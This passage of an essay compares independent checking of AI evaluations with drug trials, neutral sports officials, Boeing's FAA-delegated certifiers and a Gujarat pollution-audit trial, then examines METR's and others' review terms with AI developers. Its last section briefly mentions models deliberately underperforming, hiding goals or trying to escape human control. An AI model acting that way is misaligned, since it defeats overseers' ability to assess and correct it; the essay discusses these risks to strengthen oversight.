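A second reading can be limited to a sample. Suppose outside physicians re-mark 200 answers from the developer's model and 200 from a competitor's, and count how often the first graders were too generous. If that happened in 12% of the developer's answers and 4% of the competitor's, a sample of this size would usually reveal the difference, but it would usually miss a difference between 6% and 4%. The developer should publish the two rates separately, because a single agreement rate for all 400 answers could hide the bias, as it does in the table of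 invented scans.

Other clinical trial safeguards fit AI tests less well. Developers often announce a single score, or a finding that a model has not crossed a danger threshold. As in cancer trials without a comparison group, a grader's leniency directly affects these results even if the grader treats every model alike, so blinding the grader to the model's name does not solve the problem.

A developer may also change its model between the test and the release, whereas a drug stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy. A data monitoring committee would have little to do in a test that takes an afternoon, and the FDA doubts the value of one even for short drug trials. A committee would make more sense in a test that lasts for months and involves real patients, like Utah's pilot of AI prescriptions.

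The largest difference between drug trials and AI evaluations is who uses the results to decide whether a product can be released. A drug's maker needs a regulator's permission before selling it, and the regulator can inspect the records, demand a new adjudication or refuse the application. AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether a test is good enough for a release. Even if they adopted every form and committee in the international guideline, they could still overrule the committees.

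## How do sports choose and check their officials?

Until the early 1990s, the host country supplied both umpires for nearly every Test match, the five-day form of international cricket. The home team's national board appointed them, much as an AI developer now picks the experts who approve its tests. The International Cricket Council (ICC), the sport's governing body, began requiring one umpire from a neutral country in 1994 and two in 2002.

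The idea of neutral umpires came from a home captain, Pakistan's Imran Khan. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* (Fernando and George, 2022) recounts that in 1986 he was tired of hearing that biased umpires explained his team's strong home record, so he insisted on two Indian umpires for a match against the West Indies. He wanted outsiders so that people would believe his team's wins, and an AI developer has the same good reason to want outside experts to vouch for its evaluations.

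### What neutral umpires changed in cricket

Many disputes about cricket umpires concern the leg-before-wicket rule, or LBW. If the ball hits the batter's leg, the umpire has a few seconds to decide whether it would otherwise have hit the stumps, the three wooden posts behind the batter. If so, and a few other conditions hold, the batter is out.

*Home bias in officiating* (Sacheti, Gregory-Smith and Paton, 2015) counted these decisions in 1,000 Tests between 1986 and 2012. Each team has up to two turns at batting in a Test, called innings. The table's last column adjusts for the teams, the host country, the length of the innings and other factors.

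| Umpires | Tests | LBWs per innings, home team | LBWs per innings, away team | Adjusted home advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two home | 206 | 1.32 | 1.57 | 0.28 fewer LBWs |
| One home, one neutral | 348 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 0.13 fewer |
| Two neutral | 446 | 1.46 | 1.47 | 0.08 fewer, not statistically significant |

With two home umpires, the home team lost about 19% fewer batters to LBW than it otherwise would have. The paper describes this as roughly one extra decision per innings, but 0.28 per innings is closer to one every three or four innings. One such decision can still decide a match if the batter is good.

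Home batters may also avoid LBWs because they know the local pitches. Sacheti and colleagues assume that this advantage stayed the same over the years, so that any change in the gap between home and away teams' LBWs came from the umpires. Later figures cast doubt on this assumption. Between November 2017 and February 2020, when every Test had two neutral umpires, home teams averaged 1.28 LBWs per innings and away teams 1.60. That gap is wider than the one under two home umpires, so the gap alone is a poor measure of bias.

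Fernando and George made a better comparison, with one-day internationals. These kept two home umpires after 1994, so they indicate what would probably have happened in Tests without the new rule. Relative to one-day matches, umpires in Tests with one neutral official gave 14% more discretionary decisions against the home team and 23% fewer against the visitors. Decisions that leave umpires little discretion didn't change, which suggests that the difference came from the umpires rather than the players.

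Part of the improvement came from the remaining home umpire. Home umpires normally gave 14% more decisions against foreign teams, but this difference almost disappeared when they worked with a neutral colleague. The colleague had no say in their decisions and could hardly judge most of them from where he stood. The effect was strongest when the two had not worked together before. When the same home umpires worked without a neutral colleague a few days later, they were as biased as before.

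Two other reforms did much less. From 1992, the ICC sent a match referee to each game to watch from off the field and grade the umpires. Those grades affected promotions and contracts but had no detectable effect on bias. Replacing the second home umpire in 2002 didn't reduce bias further. The difference between the last two rows of the table is well within the range of chance, so it isn't evidence of a further reduction.

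If AI graders behave like umpires, an outsider who works alongside a developer's graders could improve their judgement more than a reviewer who reads their report a month later. The benefit may depend on the graders deciding separately. Fernando and George cite research which found that in dressage, an equestrian sport whose rules encourage judges to agree, judges favoured riders from their fellow judges' countries.

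### When home umpires returned

Pandemic travel restrictions led the ICC to bring back home umpires in July 2020. *Can Awareness Reduce (and Reverse) Identity-Driven Bias in Judgement* (Chowdhury, Jewell and Singleton, 2024) compared 63 Tests from this period with 90 from the years just before. Under neutral umpires, home batters had received 26% fewer LBWs than away batters, after adjustments. Under home umpires, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

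The paper argues that home umpires knew what people suspected of them and overcompensated. Ball-tracking reviews are a way to check this. Either team can challenge a decision, and cameras then project the ball's path. If the projection shows a clear mistake, the decision changes. If it falls within the system's margin of error, the original decision stands, which cricketers call "umpire's call".

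Home umpires gave more home batters out in these marginal cases, as would be expected if they were too hard on their own side. In innings with at least one review, the average number of home batters' challenges that ended as umpire's call rose from 0.21 to 0.47, while the average for away batters rose from 0.21 to 0.32. But clear mistakes went against away batters more often. Before the pandemic, reviews overturned an average of 0.54 out decisions per innings for home batters and the same number for away batters. Under home umpires, they overturned 0.70 for away batters and 0.51 for home batters, which suggests that umpires were wrongly giving more visitors out.

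Neither shift differed significantly between the two sides. The ICC had also allowed each team an extra review and banned players from shining the ball with saliva, and some matches had no crowd. There is therefore no sign in the data that the old favouritism returned, and only weak evidence that it reversed.

Unlike in the 1980s, the ICC rather than the home board also chose these umpires, from its own panel, and could drop them for poor work, while television showed their mistakes. The pandemic brought back home umpires but not their appointment by home boards, so it can't show what would happen if national boards chose umpires again.

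In the ICC's *Two reviews per team per innings confirmed for T20 World Cup*, its executive Geoff Allardice says that home umpires had "performed extremely well". He was assessing his own organisation's arrangement, but the reviews broadly support him. According to Joseph, in *Does the presence of neutral umpires mitigate bias in cricket*, former players still wanted neutral umpires back to remove any appearance of bias, and from May 2022 the ICC required one neutral umpire on the field in each Test. One is enough if Fernando and George are right that a second neutral umpire adds nothing.

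### Who picks the judges in skating and ski jumping

Figure skating and ski jumping both use panels of judges from several countries. Ski jumping's international federation selects the judges for events such as the Olympics, while each national skating federation selects its own (Zitzewitz 2014, *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*). Zitzewitz found that the ski-jumping federation picked the judges who had favoured their compatriots least, while the skating federations picked those who had favoured them most.

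Judges seem to have responded to this. Ski jumping judges showed less favouritism at minor events, where a bad record could keep them from judging at the Olympics, while skating judges showed more, perhaps because their federations were watching.

In skating, judges ranked their compatriots about 0.45 standard deviations higher than the rest of the panel did, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of the judges' opinions of a single performance. The other judges also gave a skater higher marks when a compatriot was on the panel, which Zitzewitz takes as evidence of vote trading. Each of them added about a third as much as the compatriot did, but there were more of them. If the compatriot on a panel of nine adds three hundredths of a point and the other eight judges add one hundredth each, the compatriot accounts for 3/11, or 27%, of the skater's advantage. Removing judges with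 an obvious conflict of interest would not have removed the marks that others gave as a favour.

Ski-jumping judges also gave their compatriots higher marks. But the other four judges marked those jumpers down slightly, so having a compatriot on the panel brought no advantage overall.

*Nationalistic bias among international experts*, a later study by Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, covered the ski jumping seasons from 2010/11 to 2016/17. It again found that judges favoured their compatriots, but found no sign that the rest of the panel made up for it. Science Norway reports that Russian judges, among the most partial, gave compatriots 0.22 style points more than other judges did. The standard deviation of the marks for a single jump is 0.3 points, so this bias is about 0.7 standard deviations. It is larger than the skating average, though it describes only one country's judges.

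Central appointment therefore didn't produce impartial judges. The two sports also differ in ways unrelated to appointments. For example, much of a ski jumper's score comes from the measured length of the jump, which leaves judges less of the score to trade. The clearest lesson is that a body that wants its own side to win will tend to choose judges who help it, even if all the candidates are qualified.

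### Hiding the judges' names

At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French skating judge said that her federation had pressed her to vote for a Russian pair in exchange for a Russian vote for French ice dancers, though she later took this back. The International Skating Union responded to the allegation by no longer revealing which judge gave which mark, reasoning that a judge who had promised a vote could then break the promise in secret. Critics objected that outsiders could no longer catch a biased judge.

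In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption*, Zitzewitz (2012) worked around the missing names by comparing each skater's marks at events with and without a compatriot on the panel. The advantage of having a compatriot judge grew by about 20% after the reform. This increase was not statistically significant, which his 2014 article does not mention. But panels had also grown, from an average of 8.4 judges to 11.1, which should have diluted any one judge's influence. The results show no sign of the clear fall in bias that the reform's supporters had hoped for.

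Skating then adopted a new scoring system in which a formula sets the value of each planned jump and spin. Having a compatriot on the panel did not affect those values or the deductions for falls, but it still raised the marks that depended on a judge's opinion. Similarly, the scores given by the forensic psychologists hired by opposing sides differed less on the more standardised of their two instruments.

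The skating union restored the judges' names in 2016, which made individual judges easier to check, though the favouritism continued. BuzzFeed News' *The Edge* examined more than 1,600 performances and found that judges gave skaters from their own country an average advantage of 3.4 points. Dumoulin and Mercier, in *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges*, mention that the union suspended two Chinese judges it suspected of favouring Chinese skaters at the 2018 Olympics. When an AI developer publishes only its graders' pooled scores, outsiders can't easily check individual graders, just as skating fans couldn't easily check individual judges before 2016.

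Other remedies have side effects too. Braeunig (2025) reviews the research in *National bias in international sports judging* and finds that existing countermeasures have had limited success. Larger panels, for instance, make it more likely that one of the judges comes from a competitor's own country. When skating enlarged its panels, the share of competitors with such a judge rose from 53% to 69%.

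### Basketball referees and bad publicity

The economists Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers studied foul calls in the National Basketball Association (NBA) over 13 seasons up to 2004. Three referees work each game, and the mix of black and white referees varies from night to night, so comparing a player's fouls under different crews can reveal bias. Crews called up to 4% fewer fouls against players when the crew's race matched the player's.

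The New York Times reported the study in May 2007, three years before its formal publication, and the league rejected it. The league's best objection was that Price and Wolfers had used public game records that don't show which of the three referees called each foul. The NBA had that information, and an analysis it had commissioned of two and a half seasons of calls found no bias.

Knowing who made each call is an advantage, but not knowing is more likely to hide a bias than to create one. The league's analysis covered far fewer seasons, and the league was judging its own employees with data it kept private. Three outside experts the newspaper consulted found the economists' case more convincing.

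Price and Wolfers later studied the bias again with Devin Pope and found that it disappeared after the media coverage, according to a summary by Chowdhury and colleagues. It had persisted in the seasons between the end of the original data and the news reports, so it wasn't already fading. The league still appointed the same kind of referees and said that it had taken no specific action in response to the study. Referees may have corrected their bias after reading about it.

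Another possible explanation is a betting scandal. In July 2007, two months after the article, the public learned that the referee Tim Donaghy had bet on NBA games, and all referees came under much closer scrutiny. The follow-up can't fully separate the effects of the two events. Publicity also doesn't always reduce bias. Chowdhury and colleagues cite research finding that Israeli judges still favoured litigants from their own ethnic group several years after a study had documented this.

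Baseball provides some further support for measurement. *Batter Out* (2007), from the University of Texas at Austin, describes a study in which umpires called more strikes for pitchers of their own race or ethnicity, and electronic monitoring reduced this favouritism. Cricket's match referees did not reduce favouritism, perhaps because they gave an umpire one overall grade after the match, while the baseball system checked individual pitches.

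### Taking drug tests away from the promoter

A sports federation that runs its own drug tests has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the stars it might have to ban. In weightlifting, for example, investigators led by the Canadian lawyer Richard McLaren reported in 2020 that the international federation had 40 positive tests hidden in its records.

The International Testing Agency, based in Lausanne, began work in 2018, after the scandal over Russia's state-run doping programme. Federations can hand their anti-doping work to the agency, which then decides whom to test and when, and pursues the cases that follow. Laboratories analyse the samples under code numbers instead of athletes' names. Dozens of federations, including weightlifting's, now use the agency, and it has run the testing at several Olympic Games.

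This separates the promoter from the tester in daily work. A federation's president can no longer secretly exempt a champion from testing or hide a result. The separation is less complete in funding and governance. Federations pay the agency for its services, and many could switch to another provider. The International Olympic Committee helped fund the agency's launch, and the original five-member board included one representative of the committee and one of the international federations. The agency therefore resembles an outside evaluator hired by an AI developer, although the World Anti-Doping Agency sets the rules and checks that both the federations and the agency follow them.

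It is hard to measure how much the change has helped. A rise in positive tests could mean that more athletes are doping or that the agency is catching more of them, and a fall could mean better deterrence or weaker testing. Umpires are easier to study because ball tracking can show that a particular decision was wrong.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Cricket's laws are the same for both teams, and neither team writes them, so neutral umpires could make the game fairer just by applying the laws evenly. In an AI evaluation, the developer often writes the rules as well, as DeepMind did when it set AlphaStar's speed limit. An outside umpire could have confirmed that AlphaStar kept to the limit of 22 actions in five seconds, but not that the limit was set at the right level.

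Sport also produces enough decisions for researchers to detect a small bias. If LBWs vary from innings to innings about as much as random events would, researchers need about 290 home innings and 290 away innings, or roughly 165 Tests, for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.28 LBWs per innings. They could wait for those matches because cricket continued under the same rules. When a developer asks one biologist to probe one model for two days, nobody can use statistics to determine whether that biologist was too lenient. By the time there are enough similar cases to compare, the models and the tests will have changed.

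Some AI evaluations produce thousands of comparable judgements, such as physicians' ratings of chatbot replies or professionals' comparisons of documents. Skating is a better guide than cricket for these evaluations because several judges mark the same performance. This meant Zitzewitz could detect a bias of the size found in skating from only 20 to 25 performances. A developer could make the same check possible by publishing each grader's marks whenever outside graders re-mark a sample of the answers.

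## Can certifiers on a company's payroll be made to answer to someone else?

Boeing chooses and employs many of the people who certify that its aircraft meet US safety rules. While they do this work, they must act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the government agency that regulates aircraft safety. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories similarly chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. A randomised trial there tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

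### How Boeing's employees certify for the regulator

An aircraft maker needs the FAA's approval for each new design, and every finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery. Federal law lets the agency delegate much of this work. Under the current system, Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorises a company to have some of its employees, known as unit members, make findings on the agency's behalf. For example, a unit member may watch a test of a new part and decide whether the result satisfies the rules. The member must decide independently of the company, even though the company pays the member's salary.

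According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing employed about 1,500 certifiers while developing the 737 MAX. Under an earlier system, the FAA had appointed individual engineers, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the later system, Boeing could appoint certifiers with little FAA involvement, and its managers and advisers filtered the questions that reached the agency, which spared the FAA's specialists many enquiries. But an engineer who had done the job under both systems told The Seattle Times that the later one lacked a check the earlier one had, because certifiers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would.

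The main argument for delegation is that the FAA doesn't have enough people. Its office for overseeing Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. There were about 60 Boeing certifiers for each FAA engineer. To do all the work itself, the agency would have to hire hundreds of specialists, who would still know less about a particular aircraft than engineers who had worked on it for years. Regulators in other countries delegate for the same reason.

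Delegation is also compatible with very safe flying. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, and US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Pilots, airlines and proven older designs also contributed to that record, so it doesn't show that delegation made flying safer.

The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk items and keep new or safety-critical ones for itself. On the 737 MAX, it had delegated 28 of 87 tasks (32%) in 2013, but 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft.

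### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led new flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA had at first reserved the right to review MCAS, but late in the process handed final approval back to Boeing. The FAA's certification engineers examined the software in detail only after the first crash.

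Boeing surveyed its certifiers in November 2016, and more than 520 answered, about a third of the total. Of these, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, most of them more than once, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion about their dual role. Certifiers who had felt pressure may have been more likely to reply, or more afraid to. But even if nobody else had felt any, about 200 people had, or more than one in eight of all Boeing's certifiers. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure, but this doesn't show that they felt safe doing so.

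This pressure is harder to connect to the crashes. Insurance Journal reports that the Department of Transportation's inspector general found evidence from the same period of undue pressure on Boeing's certifiers, but none of it directly concerned work on the MAX.

The House committee's report, which its Democratic staff wrote, has stronger evidence of a different failure, in which several certifiers knew about problems that the FAA did not. In 2016, after a test pilot struggled with MCAS activating repeatedly, one of them asked about it. Boeing concluded that there was "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments, and nobody told the FAA. Other certifiers knew that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had found the result catastrophic. They didn't tell the FAA either, because no rule specifically required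 it.

A certifier who felt no pressure could still have kept quiet in these cases, so protecting certifiers' pay would not have been enough to get the information to the FAA. Certifiers also needed a duty to report such concerns and an easy way to reach the agency's engineers.

Putting certifiers on the government's payroll would not guarantee independence either. In a survey that ended in early 2020, 56% of respondents from the FAA's own certification service believed that external pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff who received the survey answered it, so the true share could be quite different. But the committee also found cases of senior FAA managers overruling the agency's technical experts in ways that suited Boeing.

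### What the 2020 law changed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Boeing still selects its certifiers, but since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new one. The law also requires the FAA to assign them advisers from its own staff and bars company supervisors from interfering with their work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems like MCAS, even when their own employees do the certifying.

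Two months later, the inspector general's office (DOT OIG) reported that Boeing's structure still did not ensure that its certifiers were independent enough. Around the same time, according to HSToday, Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases in which the FAA alleged undue pressure or interference. The sum is small for a company of Boeing's size, though the new law allows larger penalties.

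Boeing then moved the management of its certifiers away from the business units whose aircraft they assess, and in 2022 appointed an ombudsperson to advise them. The law had also called for an outside review, for which an expert panel conducted more than 250 interviews. The panel's 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, concludes that the restructuring reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. However, Boeing could still punish a certifier through salary decisions or the ranking it used for furloughs (temporary lay-offs).

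Some engineers rarely dealt with their new supervisors and in practice still reported to the old ones. Supervisors who influenced an engineer's pay and career could also take part in the yearly audit of that engineer's certification work. Some certifiers told the panel that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers treated them differently or changed their assignments when they hadn't requested it. The panel didn't measure how often this happened. It had asked Boeing for figures on whether the reforms were working, but Boeing provided none.

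FAA staff also told the panel that the agency's managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled both a certifier and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. A certifier who resists a supervisor at Boeing needs to know that the FAA will support the decision. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, including seven addressed to the agency alone and two addressed to the agency and Boeing together.

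### Taking turns with the regulator

The later dispute over Boeing's authority concerned individual aircraft rather than designs. The FAA took over the final airworthiness checks on every new 737 MAX in 2019 and on every new 787 in 2022. In January 2024, a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight. That October, DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the agency's processes for dealing with Boeing's production problems were ineffective, so the FAA's ability to check Boeing's work had not kept up with its legal power to do so.

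In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a certifier to sign off on a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the certifier had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The pressure that certifiers had described in 2016 evidently persisted, but this certifier had at least reached a conclusion that was unwelcome to the company.

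Later that month, the FAA let Boeing resume some of the final checks, alternating weeks with government inspectors. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that both groups of inspectors had similar findings, and that in July 2026 the agency returned the checks on all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft to Boeing. Government inspectors still oversee the factories, and the FAA says they can now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production.

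Alternating weeks between Boeing's certifiers and FAA inspectors was a sensible test. Aircraft from neighbouring weeks should be much alike, so if the certifiers had been lenient, they would probably have found fewer faults than the inspectors. But the certifiers knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own staff, and they may be less careful now that the comparison has ended. The test also can't show how they would judge a novel design, where the rules leave more room for argument than in the final check of a familiar aircraft.

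### The audit trial in Gujarat

Gujarat requires factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory normally chooses a state-licensed private auditor, agrees on a fee and pays it. Auditors may lose a client if they report too much pollution, and they save the cost of measuring if they invent a reading.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. The trial covered 473 plants, of which chance assigned about half to the new system. At these plants:

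- The researchers assigned auditors at random, so the plant had no say in the choice.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee that was high enough to cover proper measurement.
- Independent technical staff measured again at a random sample of the plants, and the auditors knew this could happen.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings proved accurate.

The other plants still chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit.

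A pass under the old system was therefore almost no evidence that a plant met the limit. Out of every 100 plants, about 93 passed, but only 41 met the limit. Even if all 41 passed, only 44% of passes (41/93) were correct, compared with 41% if someone had passed every plant without visiting any.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a pollution limit. Harvard Business School's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a summary for managers, describes ordinary audits as 80% more likely to make a plant look cleaner than it was. That greatly understates the difference, because an 80% reduction means false passes were five times as common under the old system. If the same reduction applied to the particulate readings, the 52 false passes per 100 plants would fall to about ten, and about 80% of passes would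 be correct.

Some firms audited both kinds of plant, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied than where the plant was their client, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Unlike the auditors who judged invented cases, these firms were doing their usual work and had their business at stake.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. This modest average effect came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator could close a plant for serious violations.

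The trial can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because random assignment, central payment and re-measurement all began together at the same plants. Auditors may have become honest mainly because someone might check their readings, in which case plants could perhaps have continued to choose them. Or the checks may have worked only because a plant could no longer replace an auditor who reported a violation. The fixed fee could also have helped by paying for real measurements. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, so its effect is a little easier to separate, but by then the auditors had a year's experience of the new system.

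### What an AI developer could copy

The table compares how much control the company kept in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the certifier | Who controls the certifier's pay | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, during development of the 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing | The FAA, with about 45 staff |
| Boeing, since the 2020 law | Boeing, with the FAA's approval | Boeing | The FAA, with advisers assigned to certifiers |
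| Gujarat, ordinary audits | The plant | The plant | The state regulator, without routine re-measurement |
| Gujarat, trial | Chance | A central fund, at a fixed rate | Independent staff, who re-measured a random sample |

Boeing's certifiers had a legal duty to the FAA, but the company still decided their pay and promotion. Gujarat's auditors remained private businesses, but under the new system the plants they audited could not reward or dismiss them. Both cases suggest that a formal duty to the public matters less than who controls an expert's next job and whether anybody repeats the work. The evidence from Gujarat is much stronger because the trial had a comparison group, while Boeing's reforms coincided with many other changes.

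An industry could still fund such a system. If every plant paid the same fee into the central fund, no auditor would depend on a particular company. AI developers could pay for graders in the same way. Random assignment is harder, though, when the job requires specialised knowledge that few people have, which is also what makes delegation attractive. Many firms can measure dust in a chimney, but hardly anyone outside Boeing knew MCAS well, and only a few biologists can judge a model's advice on dangerous pathogens.

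Both fields also had a legal standard. An auditor in Gujarat had to compare a chimney's emissions with a legal limit, and a second team could repeat the measurement. Aviation rules leave more to judgement, and the 737 MAX was certified under them but was still dangerous. AI has even less to certify against, since no law defines how much help a model may give a novice who wants to make a weapon. Two unbiased experts could therefore disagree about how much help is too much.

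Finally, each field had a regulator with the power to act on what the certifiers found. Gujarat's worst polluters cleaned up because the state could close them, and Boeing can't deliver an aircraft without a certificate. Anyone who licenses private AI verifiers would need similar power, and enough technical staff to re-run some of the verifiers' tests. The FAA had the legal power before the 737 MAX crashes, but too few of its engineers understood what Boeing's employees had approved.

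## What would independent expert review of an AI evaluation require?

No regulator oversees most AI evaluations, so an outside reviewer's powers come almost entirely from an agreement with the developer. METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 is the best-documented example, because METR describes its terms in each review. The table compares those terms with the ones OpenAI published for its outside testers in November 2025.

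| | METR's spring review of Anthropic | METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by the developer | No money, but free tokens | No money, but free tokens | Offered to every assessor, as money or free use of models |
| Access | A private supplement to the risk report, and answers to questions | Eleven weeks with internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Normally the model due for release, and more where a test needs it |
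| Developer's power over publication | Could veto the review or redact it | Could redact anything non-public | Must approve publications in writing |
| What the reviewer may reveal about that power | Whether redactions occurred | Whether redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on them | The contract terms themselves are confidential |

In the spring, Anthropic could have blocked METR's review altogether but removed nothing from it. In the autumn, it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. By then METR had seen far more information that a competitor would want, so its better access had made control over publication more important.

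### Who appoints the reviewer and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and the consulting firm Accenture. In October it was also in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, and he considers all four good picks. But evaluators know that even a company that has chosen well can choose differently the next year.

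Someone other than management could appoint reviewers without any new law. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, could use its existing authority to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. If the trust picked the reviewer each time, reviewers would have less reason to please the managers whose work they check. They still wouldn't be fully independent of the company, because the trust is part of Anthropic's governance.

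Evaluators disagree about payment. METR relies mainly on donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. Apollo Research instead asks clients for a market-rate fee, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay until the field finds a better mechanism. Apollo refuses work whose pay depends on the outcome and bars staff from evaluating developers in which they have a financial interest.

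If they are too critical, Apollo can lose a client and METR can lose its access and free tokens. In the hostile essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which concludes that it is not, Gyges (2026) points out that tokens are AI companies' main product and are worth a lot of money. METR can't pay salaries with them, so they probably create less pressure than a fee would. But METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, and losing them would hurt. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. A team that relies on Anthropic's tokens, computers and desks only partly meets that standard.

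Pooled funding would stop a reviewer's income from depending on any one developer. Suppose developers shared a levy of $50 million a year, divided according to revenue. A company with 40% of their combined revenue would pay $20 million whatever reviewers concluded about its tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

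A fund is not enough if companies still choose the reviewers. In the United States, fees on listed companies pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor. In the Gujarat trial, a central fund paid the auditors, who were assigned at random. A fund for AI reviewers would probably need both features.

### What the reviewer can see and change

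A small METR team did the spring review, working mainly from documents. It received an internal review of Anthropic's risk report, some results from monitoring the pace of research, and the questions from the staff survey. It could also question employees in a shared chat channel. The autumn team worked at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. According to EconoTimes, METR's staff now use Anthropic's equipment and have access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams.

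OpenAI gives deeper access case by case. For GPT-5, it let some assessors test versions with fewer safeguards, and several could read the model's written reasoning, where a plan to underperform on purpose might show up. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access for embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements but argues that they fall short of that pledge.

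Readers need a way to tell a two-day test from an eleven-week stay. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is the policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe the properties of one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions. At level 4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

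In January 2026, the paper described level 1 as the peak of current practice, recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. METR's autumn access seems closer to level 2 than to level 1, but Anthropic still supplied the data, and METR had limited means of checking whether any was missing. The levels would be useful even if nobody reached the top two, because companies could no longer use the same word for every kind of outside check.

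A reviewer who sees a test only after it is finished can't fix it. METR recommended adding an "under 1%" option to Anthropic's survey, but the staff had already answered. OpenAI involved outsiders earlier when it prepared gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. It retrained the model itself to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and asked outside assessors to review the method over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response. OpenAI still made the final decisions, but it told readers which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

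Evaluators also disagree about what there is to review. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims and then report publicly, which would let a reviewer say exactly what failed. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects that companies rarely make claims structured enough to check, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. She therefore considers talk of "auditing" premature, although she thinks outside groups should aim for that role.

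Both could be right about different tests. An outsider can already check a claim such as "fewer than 5% of staff think the model could do this job", but not yet a claim that the model has no hidden goals. Until such claims can be checked, a reviewer needs the freedom to say that the company's test can't answer the question. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let auditors set their own metrics and criteria instead of only validating the company's, which matters most where methods are weakest.

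### Who controls publication

METR conducted its spring review under a mutual non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's editorial control was mainly for removing sensitive information, but because the two were still piloting the process, Anthropic could also veto the whole review. METR said at the time that it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

A veto can distort the public record even if a company never uses it, because evaluators may soften a review they fear the company will block. Readers also can't know how many reviews never appeared. Anthropic limited that problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. If the review had not appeared, people would have asked why. Medical journals require researchers to register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason.

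*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced its new approach to evaluators. Anthropic could still veto the review under the old terms, because METR had agreed to do the work before the announcement. The reviewers saw only the internal risk report. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not alter their conclusions. Sixteen days later, METR published under the new terms its review of another section of the same report.

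Under those terms, Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, but also decides what falls into them. METR describes the right more broadly for its autumn assessment, as covering any non-public information in the post. Nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so a right that broad can cover almost all of the evidence.

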